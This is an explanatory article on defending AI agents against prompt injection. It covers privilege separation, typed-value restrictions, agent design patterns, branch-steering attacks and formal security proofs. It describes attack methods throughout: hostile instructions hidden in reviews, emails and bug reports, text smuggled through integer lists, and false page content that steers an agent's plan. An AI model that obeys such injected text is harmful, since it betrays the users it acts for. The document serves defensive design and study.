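Since a model can't reliably keep instructions and data apart, some designers put the boundary outside it. They use privilege separation, an older technique from operating systems that gives risky work to a program with few permissions. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a version for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model uses tools such as email or a payment service. It works in four steps:

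1. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use. It never reads untrusted material.
2. When the task involves untrusted material, such as an email from a stranger, the privileged model passes the job to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the material and writes an answer. It may obey a hostile instruction in the email, but all it can do is write a bad answer.
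4. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label. The privileged model can tell a tool to use whatever is stored under that label, but can't read it.

This is enough for an agent that summarises emails, because only the user needs to read the summary, but not for an agent that has to fix a bug described in a public report. The privileged model can't read the report, so it would have to work without the description of the bug.

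Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, relaxed the rule to let the quarantined model send the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and items from a list the designer wrote in advance. It can also combine these values, including in lists with a small maximum length. Software enforces the format, so a hostile document can't get the quarantined model to send a sentence instead. The privileged model can send any information to the quarantined model, because the quarantined model has no say in which actions the agent takes.

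### A review becomes two scores

One of their test cases is an agent that shops online. It searches for a product that matches the user's request, looks at product pages and buys one. Anyone can post a review on those pages, so a review could include instructions for the agent.

In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and gives it two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant and coherent it is. The agent calculates the median of each score and counts the reviews.

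Suppose a backpack has four genuine reviews with support scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9. An attacker adds a fifth, instructing the agent to leave the page. The privileged model never receives those words. At worst, the attacker makes the quarantined model give the review a support score of 0, and the median of 0, 7, 8, 8 and 9 is still 8. The mean would fall from 8 to 6.4. But five such reviews would outnumber the genuine ones and lower the median to 0.

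The attacker could have gotten the same low score by writing a convincing complaint. With the restriction, a prompt injection can therefore do no more harm than a false review, which is a problem online shops already have.

The privileged model still reads the rest of the product page as ordinary text, so the design protects the agent from reviewers but not from a seller who hides instructions in the product description. To prevent that, the designer would have to restrict the description too.

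### What the restriction prevented and what it cost

Jacob and colleagues also tested an agent that arranges meetings by email and one that fixes software bugs. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
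|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

In the shopping test, the researchers added an attack to one review of the product the user wanted. They counted the attack as successful if, in at least three of five trials, the agent visited that product's page but chose something else. The percentages cover only products the agent had found when there was no attack.

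In the calendar test, the person receiving the emails tried to make the agent reveal private details of the user's other appointments. In the protected agent, a quarantined model turned each email conversation into a list of time slots chosen from a fixed set. The model stored details such as the meeting place under a label, and the agent copied them into the calendar without reading them.

The bug-fixing agent needed a more complex design. The quarantined model read the bug report and returned a category of bug, an estimate of the extent of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each identified by file number and line numbers. Another model, which never saw the report, used these values to write three repair plans. A judge model that had seen the report picked the best plan, but could return only the plan's number.

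In the shopping and calendar tests, the protection did not measurably reduce performance. In the bug-fixing test, the protected agent repaired 81 of 180 bugs, about a third fewer than the 123 repaired by the unprotected one. Bug reports often contain explanations that can't be expressed as categories and line numbers.

Each test used a single fixed attack message, so the zeros alone are weak evidence of protection against a more skilful attacker. The design is better evidence, because the privileged model receives none of the reviewer's, correspondent's or bug reporter's own words. That remains true when a developer switches to a newer model, although the number of completed tasks may change.

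### Can a number carry an instruction?

Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't contain an instruction, because an instruction needs some free text. The argument is convincing for a score from 0 to 10 but not for numbers in general. Computers store text as numbers, so a long enough integer can encode any sentence. A list of small numbers can also spell out words, with 1 for A, 2 for B and so on, and a capable model might decode them. The researchers limit the length of lists to prevent such "decoding attacks".

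The size of each number needs a limit too. If a list has n values, each with m possibilities, it carries up to

n log₂ m bits

Each review's two scores have 121 possible combinations, or about 6.9 bits, so a hundred reviews could carry about 690 bits, more than the words in ten seconds of speech. If the privileged model receives only the medians, each has at most 21 possible values, counting halves, so the two medians together carry less than 9 bits however many reviews the attacker writes. A developer could test all 441 pairs of medians, as long as the rest of the model's input stayed the same.

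*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's security system for agents, which ranks types of data by how much information each can carry. True-or-false values rank below fixed lists, and fixed lists rank below free text. A true-or-false answer limits the influence of untrusted material to one bit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's own evaluation did not use this option, so the three case studies are better evidence of how typed values work in practice.

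Even one bit of input can do harm if the designer has given it a harmful meaning, as with a yes/no button that releases payment records. Limiting the number of bits stops attackers from sending their own instructions, but designers also have to check what each permitted value can trigger.

### Six designs for agents

Privilege separation is one of several ways to keep untrusted text away from decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table summarises the patterns and some of the influence an attacker may still have.

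| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted material | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get their own document misclassified |
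| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads and a privileged model acts | Corrupt a value that the privileged model passes on unread |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted material | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once it has served its purpose | Influence the step that used the message |

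The shopping agent resembles the map-reduce pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file wrongly included, but could achieve the same by planting a real invoice.

Most of these patterns protect an honest user from a third party. Jacob and colleagues exclude jailbreaks by the user from their threat model, and they send the user's request straight to the privileged model. At the kiosk, however, the customer may be the attacker.

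The action selector and context minimisation suit this case better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a chatbot for the price of a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message, including the instruction, before the model writes its reply.

None of the six patterns suits all ten applications the researchers consider. The researchers also doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can be reliably safe.

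### Steering an agent with false facts

An attacker who can't give an agent instructions may still be able to lie to it. Jacob and colleagues leave misinformation out of their threat model, but later researchers have made vulnerability to it a main criticism of separated designs.

The difficulty is greatest for agents that operate websites. The privileged model can't see a page before it makes its plan, so the plan has to include alternatives. For example, the plan might be to issue a refund if the page shows that a parcel is lost, and otherwise to close the complaint. An attacker who can make the page show a lost parcel gets the refund without adding any instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which presents a separated agent called CaMeL-NOVA, calls this weakness branch steering.

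*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 of 74 against CaMeL-NOVA. Separation barely helped because the attacks didn't need the agent to do anything outside its plan.

Their own system, COBRA, also fixes in advance what each branch of the plan may do, such as which websites it may contact and which values it may send. If a safety-critical value is missing from the user's request and no authorised source can supply it, COBRA is meant to ask the user, and it did so in 20 of 22 such cases. None of 199 attacks succeeded. The same researchers designed those attacks and the defence, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four tests by other groups.

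COBRA kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's performance on harmless tasks in the researchers' own test. Planning blind lowered performance more clearly on a broader set of 361 computer tasks. With Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 140 tasks, while the same model working as an ordinary agent completed 184.

COBRA can't check whether a claim on a page is true. It also can't assess the meaning of free text, so if the user has authorised the agent to post a comment, COBRA can't stop the comment from being offensive. *ROPE* (2026) reports a similar gap in a different defence, where attacks still succeeded only when the agent had to take a value entirely from material that an attacker could write. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that isolation may not stop an attacker from changing the data that an agent passes to the right tool.

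A survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, suggests that many defences look better than they are because tests rarely require an agent to act on what it reads. Of 41 published defences, 34 couldn't handle tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it has read. When the researchers tested several defences on GPT-4o mini, the strongest stopped almost all attempts to make the agent use an unauthorised tool, but did much less against false information. One of these defences also cut the agent's success rate on harmless tasks to below 30%.

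### What can designers prove?

No one has a proof that a widely used language model will resist every attack, but designers can prove things about the software around it. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) uses proof-checking software to analyse simplified agents. Each agent follows a fixed plan, but its model may also obey instructions in the material it reads. Dongol compares it with an otherwise identical agent whose model never obeys such instructions. The first agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the second wouldn't also leak.

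One theorem covers a system that permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use when the agent first reads untrusted material. The system is secure in this sense whatever the instructions are, provided that each one can trigger only one action and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the system's responses. If the agent reads a hostile email before its sending tool is locked, it can leak information in between.

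The definition covers leaks but not other harmful actions, such as deleting a file. Dongol also notes that a system counts as secure if it refuses every action, so designers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

Some of these ideas are now available to developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in the company's toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted material from the main model and lets a quarantined model process it. But developers have to label their sources, and the system trusts any source they forget to label. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* lists extracting restricted values as a future step that would leave attackers "little elbow room".

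Other research systems already use such values. To compare defences, *MAS-Guard* (2026) built a version of FIDES that shows the planning model only true-or-false answers and items from fixed lists. *CapLite* (2026), a design for small models, has the model choose among values that software has extracted, but leaves message text unrestricted.

### What legitimate users lose

Replacing free text with fixed values removes information that honest people need to convey. A shopper with an allergy can't learn from two scores that a snack contains peanuts. Someone choosing from a list of time slots can't explain that they can come at three only if their train is on time. The designer can add a value for each of these needs, but has to think of them first. Jacob and colleagues write that finding a suitable set of values for the bug-fixing agent took considerable testing.

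Restricting the input channel can exclude some people altogether. A kiosk that accepts only speech is useless to a customer who can't speak, and may misunderstand one who stammers. A flat touchscreen is hard to use for someone who can't see it. A person who can communicate only through a brain-computer speller can't use a system that accepts only speech or touch.

The kiosk can avoid much of this harm by restricting what reaches the program that places orders, rather than how customers enter them. It can accept speech, typing and button presses, and convert them all into the same item numbers and quantities. The program is then equally protected whichever channel a customer uses. Recognition errors will still affect some customers more than others, so everyone needs a way to check and correct an order before paying.

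If a request fits no permitted value, the kiosk could show the customer's own words to an employee without passing them to the model that places orders. A customer could then explain an allergy in full. But someone has to read the message and respond, which uses some of the staff time that the kiosk saves.
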